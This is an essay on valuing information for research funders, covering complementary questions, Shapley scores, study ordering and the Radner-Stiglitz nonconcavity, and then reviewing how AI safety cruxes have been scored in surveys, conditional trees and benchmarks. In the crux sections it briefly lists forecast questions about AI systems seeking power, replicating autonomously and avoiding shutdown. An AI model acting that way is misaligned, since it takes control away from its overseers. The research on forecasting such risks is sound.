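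The funder can find such bundles by asking what it would need to know before changing each current choice. It shouldn't assume that a question worth 0 alone is redundant. *All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that an answer that could not change the choice alone never lowers the value of another answer for the same decision. In the paper's example, an answer worth 0 raises the value of another from 0.068 to 0.085. When either answer could settle the choice between the two leading options, the same two answers become near-duplicates: each is worth 2.5 alone, but the second adds only 0.09 after the first.

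After bundling, a funder still has to choose projects that fit the budget. Suppose the list also contains a question worth 6 that costs one unit. A funder with two units who ranks projects by value per unit will buy that question and then C, for a total of 9, even though the same two units could buy the bundle of A and B, worth 10. With only a handful of projects, the funder can easily compare every affordable combination instead.

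### Three scores for one question

Funders often want a single number for each question, even when its value depends on what else they will know. The stand-alone value is the question's value if nothing else on the list will be known, and the last-in value is its value if everything else will be. The Shapley value is the average value the question adds across all the orders in which the questions could join the set.

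For question x on a list of n questions, the formula is

Shapley(x) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S with x) − V(S) ]

where the sum is over every set S that leaves out x, and |S| is the number of questions in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the questions in S come before x in a random order. For A, the calculation is simple. A adds 10 if B comes before it and 0 otherwise, and B comes first in half of the orders, so the Shapley value is 5.

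| Question | Stand-alone value | Last-in value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 5 | 25 | 15 |

The stand-alone value is the right score for a funder who will study one question and then choose. The last-in value is right for a funder who already has the other answers or is considering cutting one question from a full programme. The last-in value is not always the higher of the two, as the programme that costs 20 showed. Each last-in value measures the loss from cutting one question while keeping the rest, so a funder can't add them up to find the loss from several cuts. Here they sum to 25, but the whole list is worth only 15.

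*The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea behind the last-in value to measure what an AI model's predictions add to people's own judgments. In the study, 421 people estimated house prices before and after seeing predictions from one of two models. The models were about equally accurate, but one used two features of each house that participants couldn't interpret, so its predictions gave them more new information. That model's predictions reduced their average error by 6.27 percentage points, compared with 5.65 for the other's.

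Shapley values always add up to the value of the whole list, so they are useful for dividing the cost or credit of a joint project among its parts. Guo and colleagues use them to divide the value of an individual prediction among the features behind it.

But a question's Shapley value doesn't measure the return on funding that question alone. If A has a Shapley value of 5 and costs 4 to study, the difference is 1. A funder who studies only A loses 4 if nobody else studies B, and gains 6 if someone else is already studying it.

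Ranking questions by Shapley value can therefore go wrong when the budget does not cover a whole bundle. If the budget covers one question, the ranking puts A and B first, although C is the only sensible choice. Each condition of the three-condition programme has a Shapley value of about 1.67. A funder who can afford two questions and follows the ranking would buy two of these conditions rather than two separate questions worth 1 each, and would get 0 instead of 2.

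### Two funders with one question each

Suppose one funder can study A and another can study B. Each study costs 4, both funders publish their results, and both want the same programme to go ahead if it will succeed. Each funder values its own question alone at 0, so neither pays for a study, even though the two studies together would cost 8 and be worth 10.

The table shows the combined gain after research costs.

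| | Second funder studies B | Second funder doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First funder studies A | 2 | −4 |
| First funder doesn't | −4 | 0 |

If both funders are paying for a study, or neither is, neither funder can improve the result by changing its decision alone. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, because the funders agree about which outcome is best but each needs to know what the other will do.

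Let q be the probability that the second funder will study B. Studying A is then worth 10q to the first funder, which exceeds the cost of 4 if q is above 0.4. A's stand-alone value is correct only if the second funder will certainly not study B (q = 0), its last-in value only if the second funder certainly will (q = 1), and its Shapley value only if the two are equally likely (q = 0.5).

The funders could pool their money and buy both answers as a single project. They could also keep separate budgets, with the first funder promising to pay for A only if the second pays for B. The first funder would then no longer risk spending 4 on an answer that nobody can use, and the second would choose between a combined gain of 2 and a gain of 0. An unconditional promise would also make B worth studying, but the first funder would lose 4 if the second didn't pay for B.

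A conditional promise may not be enough if the funders have different stakes. Suppose each study costs 4, the research is worth 7 to the first funder and 3 to the second, and each funder cares only about its own gains and costs. If each pays for its own study, the first gains 3 and the second loses 1, so the second will refuse even if the first has already committed. If the first contributes 2 towards the study of B, each gains 1. Any contribution between 1 and 3 would leave both better off than doing nothing.

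Something similar can happen when people acquire information one after another. Shah and colleagues describe work by Liang and Mu (2020) on learning traps, in which a community stops using a complementary source too early because it adds little to what people know at the time.

Rewarding people for the immediate effect of their results could make coordination harder. *Informational Substitutes* analyzes prediction markets, where traders earn money by improving a shared forecast. If their information is complementary in a strong enough sense, they delay revealing it for as long as possible, because each piece improves the forecast more once the others are public. Two research teams that have already answered A and B could face the same incentive if each gets credit only for how much its own result improves the funder's decision, because the first to publish would get credit for 0 and the second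 for 10.

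## Does it matter in what order, and how thoroughly, the questions are studied?

A funder that chooses a fixed set of questions pays for every study before seeing any results. It can often save money by funding one study first and using the result to decide whether the next is worth funding.

The programme costs 60 and pays 100 if A and B both hold, and each has a probability of 0.5. Answering either question alone is worth 0, and answering both is worth 10. If a study that settles one question costs k, a funder who commissions both studies at once gains 10 − 2k on average. A funder who starts with A needs to study B only if A holds, because otherwise the programme can't succeed. A holds half the time, so the average research cost is 1.5k and the average gain is 10 − 1.5k.

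| Cost of each study | Gain from both at once | Gain from A first, then B if A holds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | −2 | 1 |
| 6.67 | −3.3 | 0 |
| 8 | −6 | −2 |

Under both plans, the funder runs the programme in the same cases, but the highest price worth paying for each study rises from 5 to about 6.67.

Studying the questions one at a time saves money only if an answer can end the research early. In the example of two factors that have to match, with each equally likely to take either form, learning the first doesn't settle the decision, and learning the second is worth 5 whatever the first turns out to be. The funder would always go on to the second study, so waiting for the first result saves nothing.

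### The value of a first answer

Griffin and Claxton (2007), in *Interpreting the Expected Value of Perfect Information About Parameters*, define two measures for research done in stages. The conditional EVPPI of B is the value of learning B for someone who has already learned A. When the programme costs 60, that value is 20 if A holds and 0 if A fails. The average of the two, 10, is B's last-in value.

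The sequential EVPPI is the value of a plan to study A and then B, with the option to stop after A. It combines the value of learning both when the funder continues with the value of learning only A when it stops. Suppose the programme costs 40, so that good news about A alone justifies running it. After good news, learning B would add 20. If a study of B costs 10, the funder continues after good news, and the plan is worth 15 before research costs. If the study costs 25, the funder always stops after A, and the plan is worth 5.

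When Griffin and Claxton presented this work at a medical decision-making conference, they reported a recent observation that a parameter with zero EVPPI in a one-off study can have a high EVPPI as part of a sequence. Parameter A is an example when the programme costs 60. Their journal article with Welton, *Exploring the Research Decision Space* (2010), makes the milder claim that a parameter with low EVPPI in a one-off study can have a high EVPPI as part of a sequence.

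Miller (1975) pointed out in *The Value of Sequential Information* that when more information is for sale, a first answer helps someone both make the original decision and decide whether to pay for more answers. Its value therefore depends on the prices of the other answers. When the programme costs 60, being able to study A first is worth half the amount by which B's value of 20 exceeds the price of studying B. That is 9 if studying B costs 2, 7 if it costs 6, and 0 if it costs 20 or more.

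If a sequence like this is worth starting, it is worth continuing for as long as the answers are good, because each good answer raises the value of the remaining studies and the money already spent can't be recovered. A sequence that isn't worth starting can still be worth finishing if someone else does the first part. At a price of 8 per study, the funder shouldn't start, but if somebody else publishes a finding that A holds, the funder should pay 8 for B, which is now worth 20.

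### Which condition to study first

When A and B are equally likely to fail and equally expensive to study, the order makes no difference. Otherwise, the funder wants to find a fatal problem as cheaply as possible.

Suppose two independent conditions must both hold, and the funder will run the programme only if it knows that they do. The first has a probability f₁ of failing and costs c₁ to study, and the second has a probability f₂ and a cost c₂. Starting with the first condition costs c₁ + (1 − f₁)c₂ on average, and starting with the second costs c₂ + (1 − f₂)c₁. Subtracting c₁ + c₂ from both leaves −f₁c₂ and −f₂c₁, so the first condition should come first if f₂c₁ is less than f₁c₂, or

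c₁/f₁ < c₂/f₂

The funder should therefore start with the condition that has the lowest cost divided by its probability of failing. The same rule works for a longer list. Swapping two neighbouring studies doesn't affect the studies before them or change the chance that the funder reaches the studies after them, so only the comparison above matters. Any order that breaks the rule has two neighbours the wrong way round, and swapping them lowers the average cost.

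Suppose a programme costs 60 and pays 150 if three independent conditions all hold: people want the service, the technology works, and the local authority grants a permit.

| Condition | Cost of study | Probability of failing | Cost ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 4 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Technology | 9 | 0.6 | 15 |
| Permit | 1 | 0.05 | 20 |

The rule gives the order demand, technology, permit, which differs from both the cheapest-first order and the order that starts with the likeliest failure.

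| Plan | Average research cost |
|---|---|
| Demand, technology, permit | 9.64 |
| Permit, demand, technology (cheapest first) | 9.93 |
| Technology, demand, permit (likeliest failure first) | 10.84 |
| Permit, technology, demand (worst order) | 11.07 |
| All three at once | 14 |

Being willing to stop matters more here than choosing the best order. Even the worst order saves 2.93 compared with studying all the questions at once, and the best order saves only another 1.43.

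In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Steinhardt (2018) similarly recommends ranking the tasks in an uncertain project by how informative they are per unit of time. He argues that doing the easiest or quickest tasks first is often counterproductive. One of his measures is the failure rate, and if we count cost in time, the rule above also puts the highest probability of failure per unit of time first.

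### When the rule fails

The rule assumes that every study is worth doing if the funder reaches it. In the example, the permit check prevents a loss of 60 in the 5% of cases where the permit would be refused, so it is worth 3 to a funder who knows that the other conditions hold. It is worth buying at a price of 1, but at a price of 4 the funder should skip it and run the programme.

Correlation between conditions can also make the rule fail. With two conditions, it doesn't affect the best order, because the average cost depends only on how often the first answer is bad. With three or more, a good answer about one condition can change the chance that another will fail. If two conditions always hold or fail together, the funder should study only one of them, but following the rule might lead it to study both in a row. Recalculating the probabilities after each answer would prevent this. That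 requires a joint probability distribution, which Rothery and colleagues recommend whenever parameters are dependent.

Even with recalculation, the rule doesn't always give the lowest average cost. Suppose there are eight equally likely cases, numbered 1 to 8, and the programme would fail in the first six. A broad study would reveal the failure in cases 2 to 5. One narrower study would reveal it in cases 1 to 3, and another in cases 4 to 6. Each study costs 1. A funder following the rule starts with the broad study, which has the highest chance of revealing a failure. But if that study finds nothing, the funder still needs both narrow ones to rule out cases 1 and 6. The average cost is 1.875, compared with 1.625 for a funder who uses only the narrow studies.

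Running the studies in parallel can be better when delay makes the programme less valuable. Suppose that waiting for a second round of research would reduce the payoff of the 60-cost programme by L. Studying in sequence loses L only when the funder runs the programme, a quarter of the time, and saves k when the second study isn't needed, half the time. It is therefore better only if L is less than 2k. If the funder must decide before a second study could finish, it must either fund both at once or fund neither. Studying both questions together is also better if one field trip can settle them for less than 1.5k, the expected cost of separate trips in sequence.

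The rule also changes when any one of several conditions would be enough. A funder looking for one supplier who can do the job will stop at the first success, so it should start with the supplier that has the lowest ratio of cost to probability of success.

### Two imperfect studies

The studies discussed so far have settled their questions. When studies can be wrong and two conditions must both hold, the value of making one study more accurate depends on how accurate the other is.

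For the programme that costs 60, suppose the study of A is right with probability a and the study of B with probability b, whether or not the condition each one tests holds. If both results are positive, the chance that both conditions hold is ab. Two positive results occur a quarter of the time, so the pair of studies is worth 0.25(100ab − 60), or 0 if that is negative.

| Accuracy of study of A | B at 70% | B at 80% | B at 90% | B at 100% |
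|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 3 | 5.25 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |

Improving the study of one question is worth more when the study of the other is more accurate. Two studies that are each right 80% of the time are worth 1 together, one perfect study and one 80% study are worth 5, and two perfect studies are worth 10. Improving the study of A from 80% to 100% adds 2.5 if the study of B is right 70% of the time, 4 if it is right 80% of the time, and 5 if it is always right. A funder that splits its money between two 70% studies learns something about each question, but not enough to change its decision.

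But a weak study can still be useful as a filter before an expensive one. Suppose an 80% study costs 1 and a perfect study costs 6. The funder gains 10 − 9 = 1 by using only perfect studies, in sequence. It does better with the following plan.

1. Pay 1 for the weak study of A, and stop if the result is negative.
2. If it is positive, pay 6 to settle B. The funder reaches this step half the time.
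3. If B holds, pay 6 to settle A. The funder reaches this step a quarter of the time.
4. Run the programme if A also holds.

The average research cost is 1 + 3 + 1.5 = 5.5. The weak study wrongly stops the research in a fifth of the cases where both conditions hold, so the gross gain falls from 10 to 8. The net gain is 2.5, compared with 1 without the weak study.

### Why a little research can be worth nothing

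The same thing can happen with one study of one question. For the programme that costs 40, a study of A is worth 0 if it is right 80% of the time, 2.5 if it is right 90% of the time, and 5 if it is always right. Raising accuracy from 50%, the level of a coin toss, to 80% therefore adds no value.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version of this result in 1984. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates and extends it. Suppose a single number measures the amount of information, with 0 meaning none. Under certain conditions, the value of information starts out flat, so a very small amount is worth almost nothing per unit. If a larger amount is worth something, the value must rise faster over some later range. Economists call this a nonconcavity, because a curve with diminishing returns everywhere would be concave.

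The result also holds when there are more than two options. Suppose someone has to state a number, and the loss is its squared distance from 1 if A holds and from 0 if A fails. With no information they say 0.5. After a study that is right 60% of the time, they say 0.6 or 0.4, and the expected loss falls by 0.01. A 70% study reduces it by 0.04 and a perfect study by 0.25. Even a weak study changes the answer here, but a study's value grows with the square of how far its accuracy exceeds 50%.

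Chade and Schlee identify two kinds of condition behind the theorem. One concerns the decision and requires the best choice to change smoothly as information is added. This can fail if the chooser is initially indifferent. If the programme cost 25, running it and declining would be equally good without research. Any positive result would then justify running it, and each percentage point of accuracy above 50% would be worth 0.25 from the start.

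The other condition is that the information must build up gradually. Suppose the funder of the 40-cost programme can buy a small chance of learning for certain whether A holds, instead of a study that is slightly better than a guess. A 1% chance of learning an answer worth 5 is worth 0.05, so there is no flat stretch. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition on the information alone under which the first small amount has no marginal value, whatever the chooser's preferences.

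Radner and Stiglitz concluded, among other things, that people will not buy small quantities of information and that demand for it can jump when the price changes. Suppose accuracy has a constant price per percentage point above 50%. For the 40-cost programme, a perfect study is worth buying at 0.09 a point, because it costs 4.5 and is worth 5. At 0.11 a point it costs 5.5, and the funder should buy no accuracy. A 75% study is never the best purchase, whatever the price per point.

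### How to measure the amount of information

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that the flat start comes from how these models measure information. Radner and Stiglitz had also said that the result depends on the measure. Whitmeyer measures the amount of information by how far a study moves someone's beliefs on average, and for each amount considers the best study for the decision. Information then has diminishing or constant returns throughout, and the first small amount always has some value if the decision is not trivial.

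This is because a funder can choose between studies at random. If a coin toss decides between a small study and a large one, the average amount of information and the average value are each halfway between those of the two studies. The best study with that average amount of information must be at least as valuable as the coin toss, so the value curve can't fall below the straight line between any two of its points.

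Whitmeyer allows Shannon's measure, among others. It assigns one bit to a perfect answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. The table compares four imperfect studies of A when the programme costs 40.

| Study of A | Information | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time either way | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| Settles the question 28% of the time, otherwise reveals nothing | 0.28 bits | 1.4 |
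| Confirms A in 46% of cases where it holds, never when it fails | 0.28 bits | 2.3 |
| Rules A out in 75% of cases where it fails, never when it holds | 0.55 bits | 0 |

The last study provides almost twice as much information as the others but is worth nothing to the funder. The funder is already declining the programme, so learning that A fails would not change its decision. If the study does not find that A fails, the probability of A rises only to 0.8, which is still too low to change the decision. The third study is the most valuable because only a positive result can change the funder's decision, and that study's positive results are always right.

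Whitmeyer also considers the opposite case, in which the funder gets the least useful study with a given amount of information. If the funder has finitely many options, a small amount of information is then worth nothing for almost any starting beliefs.

This is consistent with Chade and Schlee's proof that changing the units of information cannot remove the problem. They relabel the same series of studies, whereas Whitmeyer changes which studies are available at each amount. Which result matters to a funder depends on how much control it has over the studies. A small budget may buy something useful if the funder can ask for a study that rarely gives a false positive, but the first part of the money may be wasted if it only buys a noisier version of the full study.

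### When repeating a study has diminishing returns

The number of observations is another natural measure of information, and returns diminish from the start in several economic models that use it. Chade and Schlee explain that even a few observations reveal a lot in these models. In the earlier example of measuring a normal quantity under squared error, where the quantity and each error have variance 1, one observation is worth 0.5. In the continuous version of that model, a tenth of an observation is worth 0.091.

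We could instead vary the strength of a single experiment, such as how far a firm changes its price to learn about demand. At a tenth of full strength, the quantity affects the result a tenth as much and the error is unchanged, so the experiment is worth only 0.0099. At full strength it is again worth 0.5. Chade and Schlee suggest that counting observations suits a consumer learning about a product's quality better than it suits a firm learning about demand.

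Measuring research by the number of observations doesn't guarantee diminishing returns either. Chade and Schlee construct an example with normal errors and unlimited payoffs in which each further observation is worth more than the last. They also cite a result by Moscarini and Smith that the value of another observation must eventually fall when there are finitely many options and states.

Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, look for cases where the marginal value of information falls from the first observation onward. They assume squared error and observations that are independent once the unknown quantity is fixed. Under these assumptions, the marginal value falls exactly when each observation adds less than the one before to the variance of the best estimate, as calculated before any data arrive. This holds in several standard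 models where the best estimate is a weighted average of a starting estimate and the data, including common models for estimating a success rate or the average number of events in a period.

A second signal can reduce error more than the first when someone is already nearly sure of a yes/no fact. In Bikhchandani and Mamer's example, the initial probability is 99% and each signal is right 95% of the time. The first signal reduces the expected squared error by 0.0014 and the second by a further 0.0056, about four times as much. One unfavourable signal still leaves the probability at 84%, while two reduce it to about 22%.

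The 40-cost programme has a more irregular pattern. Suppose the funder can repeat the 80% study of A, with independent errors each time.

| Number of studies | Total value | Added by the last study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.55 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 3.55 | 0 |

Running the programme is better than declining it only if positive results outnumber negative ones by at least two. A lead of one only breaks even, so adding just one study to an even number of them never helps. A funder who buys each study only if it is worth its own cost will therefore buy none, because the first study is added to zero, which is even.

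Looking one step ahead is safe under a stronger condition that Bikhchandani and Mamer call ex post diminishing value. Whatever the results so far, the next observation must be worth no more than the previous one was before it arrived. If the next observation costs more than it is worth, it is then safe to stop, because no later one will be worth buying either. The normal model above meets this condition because the remaining variance depends only on the number of observations, not their results.

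Even when returns diminish on average, a surprising result can make the next study worth more than the last. Suppose an engineer expects about 10% of parts to be faulty, and her uncertainty about the fault rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9. Measured by the expected reduction in squared error, inspecting one part is worth 0.00074. If that part is faulty, the next inspection is worth 0.00103, because the surprise has made her less certain of the fault rate. If it is sound, the next is worth only 0.00057. If the effort of each inspection is equivalent to 0.0008 on the same scale, she might therefore be right to stop after a sound part and continue after a faulty one.

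Researchers can build this flexibility into a study by using a group sequential clinical trial, in which investigators analyse the results at planned points and may stop early. *Expected Value of Sample Information* sets out how to value such a trial by simulating its possible results and the data available when it stops. The estimated treatment effects need adjusting for the chance of stopping early, and the cost calculation includes both the extra expense of the sequential design and its potential savings. Investigators can then compare the sequential trial with a fixed-size one by subtracting each design's expected cost from the value of its results.

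## How have AI safety questions been valued so far?

AI safety researchers have published several rankings of the questions they would most like answered. Most of the scores in these rankings measure how much an answer would change a forecast, rather than how much it would improve a decision. Nearly all the scores measure the value of a single question on its own.

### Importance times tractability

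In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists about 105 areas of research on the reliability and security of AI. According to IAPS, the institute that published the survey, each specialist rated some of the areas for importance and tractability. Multiplying the two ratings gives a promise score of up to 25.

*Expert Survey* ranked forecasting AI capabilities first, and six of its ten most promising areas were ways to improve evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Eight other areas were rated highly for importance but did not seem tractable with $10 million over two years. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, by the security company Irregular, has a similar design, with one ranking by importance and another by cost-effectiveness.

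These scores have no unit of payoff, so a funder can't compare them with the cost of a study. They also treat each area separately. If two areas are useful only together, an expert who rates one has to make an assumption about whether anyone will fund the other. The rating should be close to a low stand-alone value if the expert assumes nobody will, and close to a high last-in value otherwise. A funder can't tell from the score which assumption the expert made. The six kinds of evaluation in the top ten could have the opposite problem, because a funder who buys all six might pay several times for the same warning.

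### Conditional trees

Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for cruxes about extinction from AI. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's belief about a larger question, in this case whether the human population will fall below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with a strong forecasting record) for *Conditional Trees*. Each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with definite yes or no answers.

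They scored the questions with entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If an event has probability p, its entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. Let U be the event that the larger question asks about, and C the event that the crux asks about. The crux's value in bits is the entropy of U now, minus its average entropy once the answer about C is known:

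H(P(U)) − [ P(C) H(P(U given C)) + P(not C) H(P(U given not C)) ]

Someone who already thinks extinction very unlikely has little uncertainty for a crux to resolve, so McCaslin and colleagues divide this value by H(P(U)). The result is the share of the person's uncertainty that the crux would resolve on average.

Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers used these forecasts to choose questions for a longer survey, which allowed about 20 minutes per question. They ended up with superforecasters' scores for 13 of their interview questions and ten popular questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions scored nine times as high on average as the platform questions (p = .025). Among those due between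 2050 and 2070, they scored eleven times as high, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The 11 experts in a separate group, who were much more worried about AI, each rated a random selection of the questions. The table shows some of the average scores. The last row is a platform question.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
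| AI keeps many people from voting, travelling or using their money, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system because it seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap, by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high and indicators of safety are poor, by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
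| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The samples are too small to support a ranking. Only four to six experts rated each question, and no two questions in either group had significantly different averages. One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.55% in the second row. This person gave the event a 0.5% probability but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. By the formula, the question would resolve 25% of this person's uncertainty, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven superforecasters.

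### What a tree can show about combinations

A conditional tree starts with someone's current probability for U and splits at each crux. With two yes/no cruxes there are four paths through the tree, and with four cruxes there are 16. Each path has a probability and ends in a new probability for U. This is enough to calculate a joint value, which is

H(P(U)) − Σ P(path) × H(P(U given path))

where the sum is over all the paths.

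McCaslin and colleagues collected these figures for four questions, the first four rows of the table. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the 16 combinations of outcomes, and the probability of extinction given each one. Their average probability of extinction was 0.94%, which they estimated would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did. These estimates are enough to calculate the value of all 15 groups of the four questions, including single questions, and to see which pairs are superadditive. McCaslin and colleagues used them to draw a tree of updates, but ranked the values of single questions only.

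Their simplified tree can be used to calculate a lower limit on the joint value of the questions about mass deaths and pathogens. The superforecasters put a 2.82% probability on both events happening, and would raise their forecast of extinction risk to 6.21% if both did. Learning only whether both had happened would therefore resolve about 3.7% of the uncertainty in the averaged forecast, and learning each answer separately would resolve at least as much. This figure isn't comparable with the scores for single questions in the table, which come from an earlier survey with a lower average risk and are averages of each person's score.

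The study was also unlikely to find questions that are worth much more together than alone, because the researchers chose these four for their high individual scores. Such screening would drop both of the funder's conditions when the programme costs 60. The first round of screening was unreliable even for single questions. To test it, the researchers kept one question chosen at random from the bottom half of the ranking, which was about autonomous purchasing by AI. The experts later gave it the second-highest score of the questions due by 2030.

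Interviewees could also combine conditions within one question. Ten of the 25 questions about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) joined two or more themes, usually with "and". McCaslin and colleagues suggest that most of the very best questions probably have this form. They also note that nobody can tell whether two conditions are worth more or less together without knowing how they are related. A single score for "A and B" doesn't show how they are related, because it can't be compared with scores for A and B alone.

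### Cruxes between sceptics and worried experts

The same institute ran a second project in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published the journal version as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. According to a 2024 summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

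The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that arguments made during the project were not why their estimates changed.

The participants also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The institute scored these by value of information and by value of discrimination, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce disagreement between two people. The second measure can be negative because some answers would push people further apart. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown.

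For the median pair of participants, one of the best cruxes would close about 5% of the gap between them (1.2 of 22.7 percentage points). By the other measure, at least half of each group had a crux at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen.

The institute points out that if two people disagree a lot, a single question probably can't be expected to settle much of it, because otherwise they would already disagree less. This doesn't show how much several answers together would settle. The project scored each crux separately, so the 5% doesn't show whether 20 such cruxes would close the gap. Some of them probably overlap. For example, both groups found it very informative to know whether their peers would change their minds, but the peers might do so because of the other cruxes.

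### Scoring cruxes with market prices

Asking people how they would update is slow, and their answers may be wrong. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price reflects the probability they assign. It tests how well language models can propose cruxes, applying the following procedure to each of 293 yes/no questions that had already resolved on the market Polymarket.

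1. Choose a 30-day period when the question was still open.
2. Give a model up to ten news articles from before that period, and ask it for one crux that will resolve during the period.
3. Use a second model to find out whether and when the crux resolved.
4. Compare the market's average price in the 24 hours before that time with its average in the 24 hours after.

If the price moves from p to r, the crux scores

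r log₂(r/p) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − r)/(1 − p))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a belief has moved. It is useful here because each crux resolves only one way, so nobody can observe the price that would have followed the other answer. If beliefs update correctly, the average divergence over the possible answers equals the average fall in entropy. Suppose U is true only if A and B both hold, each at even odds, so the price starts at 0.25. The price rises to 0.5 if A holds, which scores 0.21 bits, and drops to 0 if A fails, which scores 0.42 bits. The value of A is the average of the two scores, 0.31 bits.

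| Source of cruxes | Average score in bits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| Five other models | 0.009 to 0.012 | |
| Random time in the same period | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| Best time in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 |

For a question at 50%, 0.016 bits is equivalent to moving the probability about 7 percentage points up or down, 0.007 bits to moving it 5, and 0.129 bits to moving it 21. Only the three models named in the table did significantly better than random timing, and the tests were not corrected for comparing eight models. The hindsight figure is not a realistic target, because the largest price change in a month may be a response to something nobody could have predicted.

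Two further results suggest that the scores measure something useful. The scores correlate at 0.90 with a general index of the models' capabilities. When Dai and colleagues told other models how the cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6 had resolved, those models' average squared error on the original questions fell from 0.198 to 0.176. However, unrelated news can move a price in the same 48 hours. The test also uses past events, so it can't include the newest models, which may have learned the outcomes in training.

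CruxBench uses one crux per question, so it doesn't measure combinations. The method would allow several per question, but the score would still be an average over single cruxes.

A crux's score also depends on what traders already know. One question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the price, and the first crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had mostly taken the arrests into account, and the second crux scored 0.002 bits. It might have scored much more if the charges had been the first news of a suspect.

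So these scores are not strictly stand-alone values. In the example with A and B, whichever condition resolves first scores 0.31 bits on average. The second scores 1 bit if the first condition held and 0 if it failed, for an average of 0.5. These averages add up to 0.81, the joint value of A and B. Summing the scores of successive cruxes for one question would therefore estimate their joint value, if nothing else moved the price in between. To tell whether the values are superadditive, we would also need to know what the second crux would have scored if it had come first.

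### Can a model name the cruxes of its own forecasts?

In a related study, *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast the same event many times. They define a crux as a factual question on which these forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They then compared these cruxes with the ones a model had predicted in advance.

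They used 59 basketball games with nine forecasts each and 15 Metaculus questions with about 30 forecasts each. For each game or question, they pooled the predicted and actual cruxes, grouped those that meant the same thing, and calculated the share of groups that contained both kinds. They also calculated what this share would be if the labels "predicted" and "actual" were assigned at random.

| | Observed overlap | Overlap with random labels |
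|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus questions | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The predicted cruxes were therefore mostly about different things from the actual ones. Missing evidence can't explain the gap in the basketball games, because the model had read all the reports that the forecasts relied on. Missing evidence can explain some of the gap for the Metaculus questions, where the model saw only the question's text. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the gap in the basketball games by about a third. Three other families of models also showed a gap. Extracting cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better than predicting them, but still missed many of the cruxes in the basketball games.

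A funder who asks a model what to investigate could therefore get an incomplete list. If the programme costs 60 and the list includes A but leaves out B, even a perfect method would value A at 0. But Reber and colleagues count every crux equally, so the missing ones might be unimportant. They haven't tested whether the gap remains after weighting each crux by its value of information, and they don't value any combinations.

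### Moving a belief and improving a choice

Except for the survey and the study of models' own cruxes, these projects value an answer by how much it changes a belief. Like information gain, this measure can differ from what the answer is worth to someone making a decision. The table compares the two for the funder's original programme. The first row shows how much each answer reveals about whether both conditions hold, and the other rows show what the answers are worth to the funder.

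| Measure | A or B alone | Both | Interaction value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Payoff if the programme costs 25 | 12.5 | 18.75 | −6.25 |
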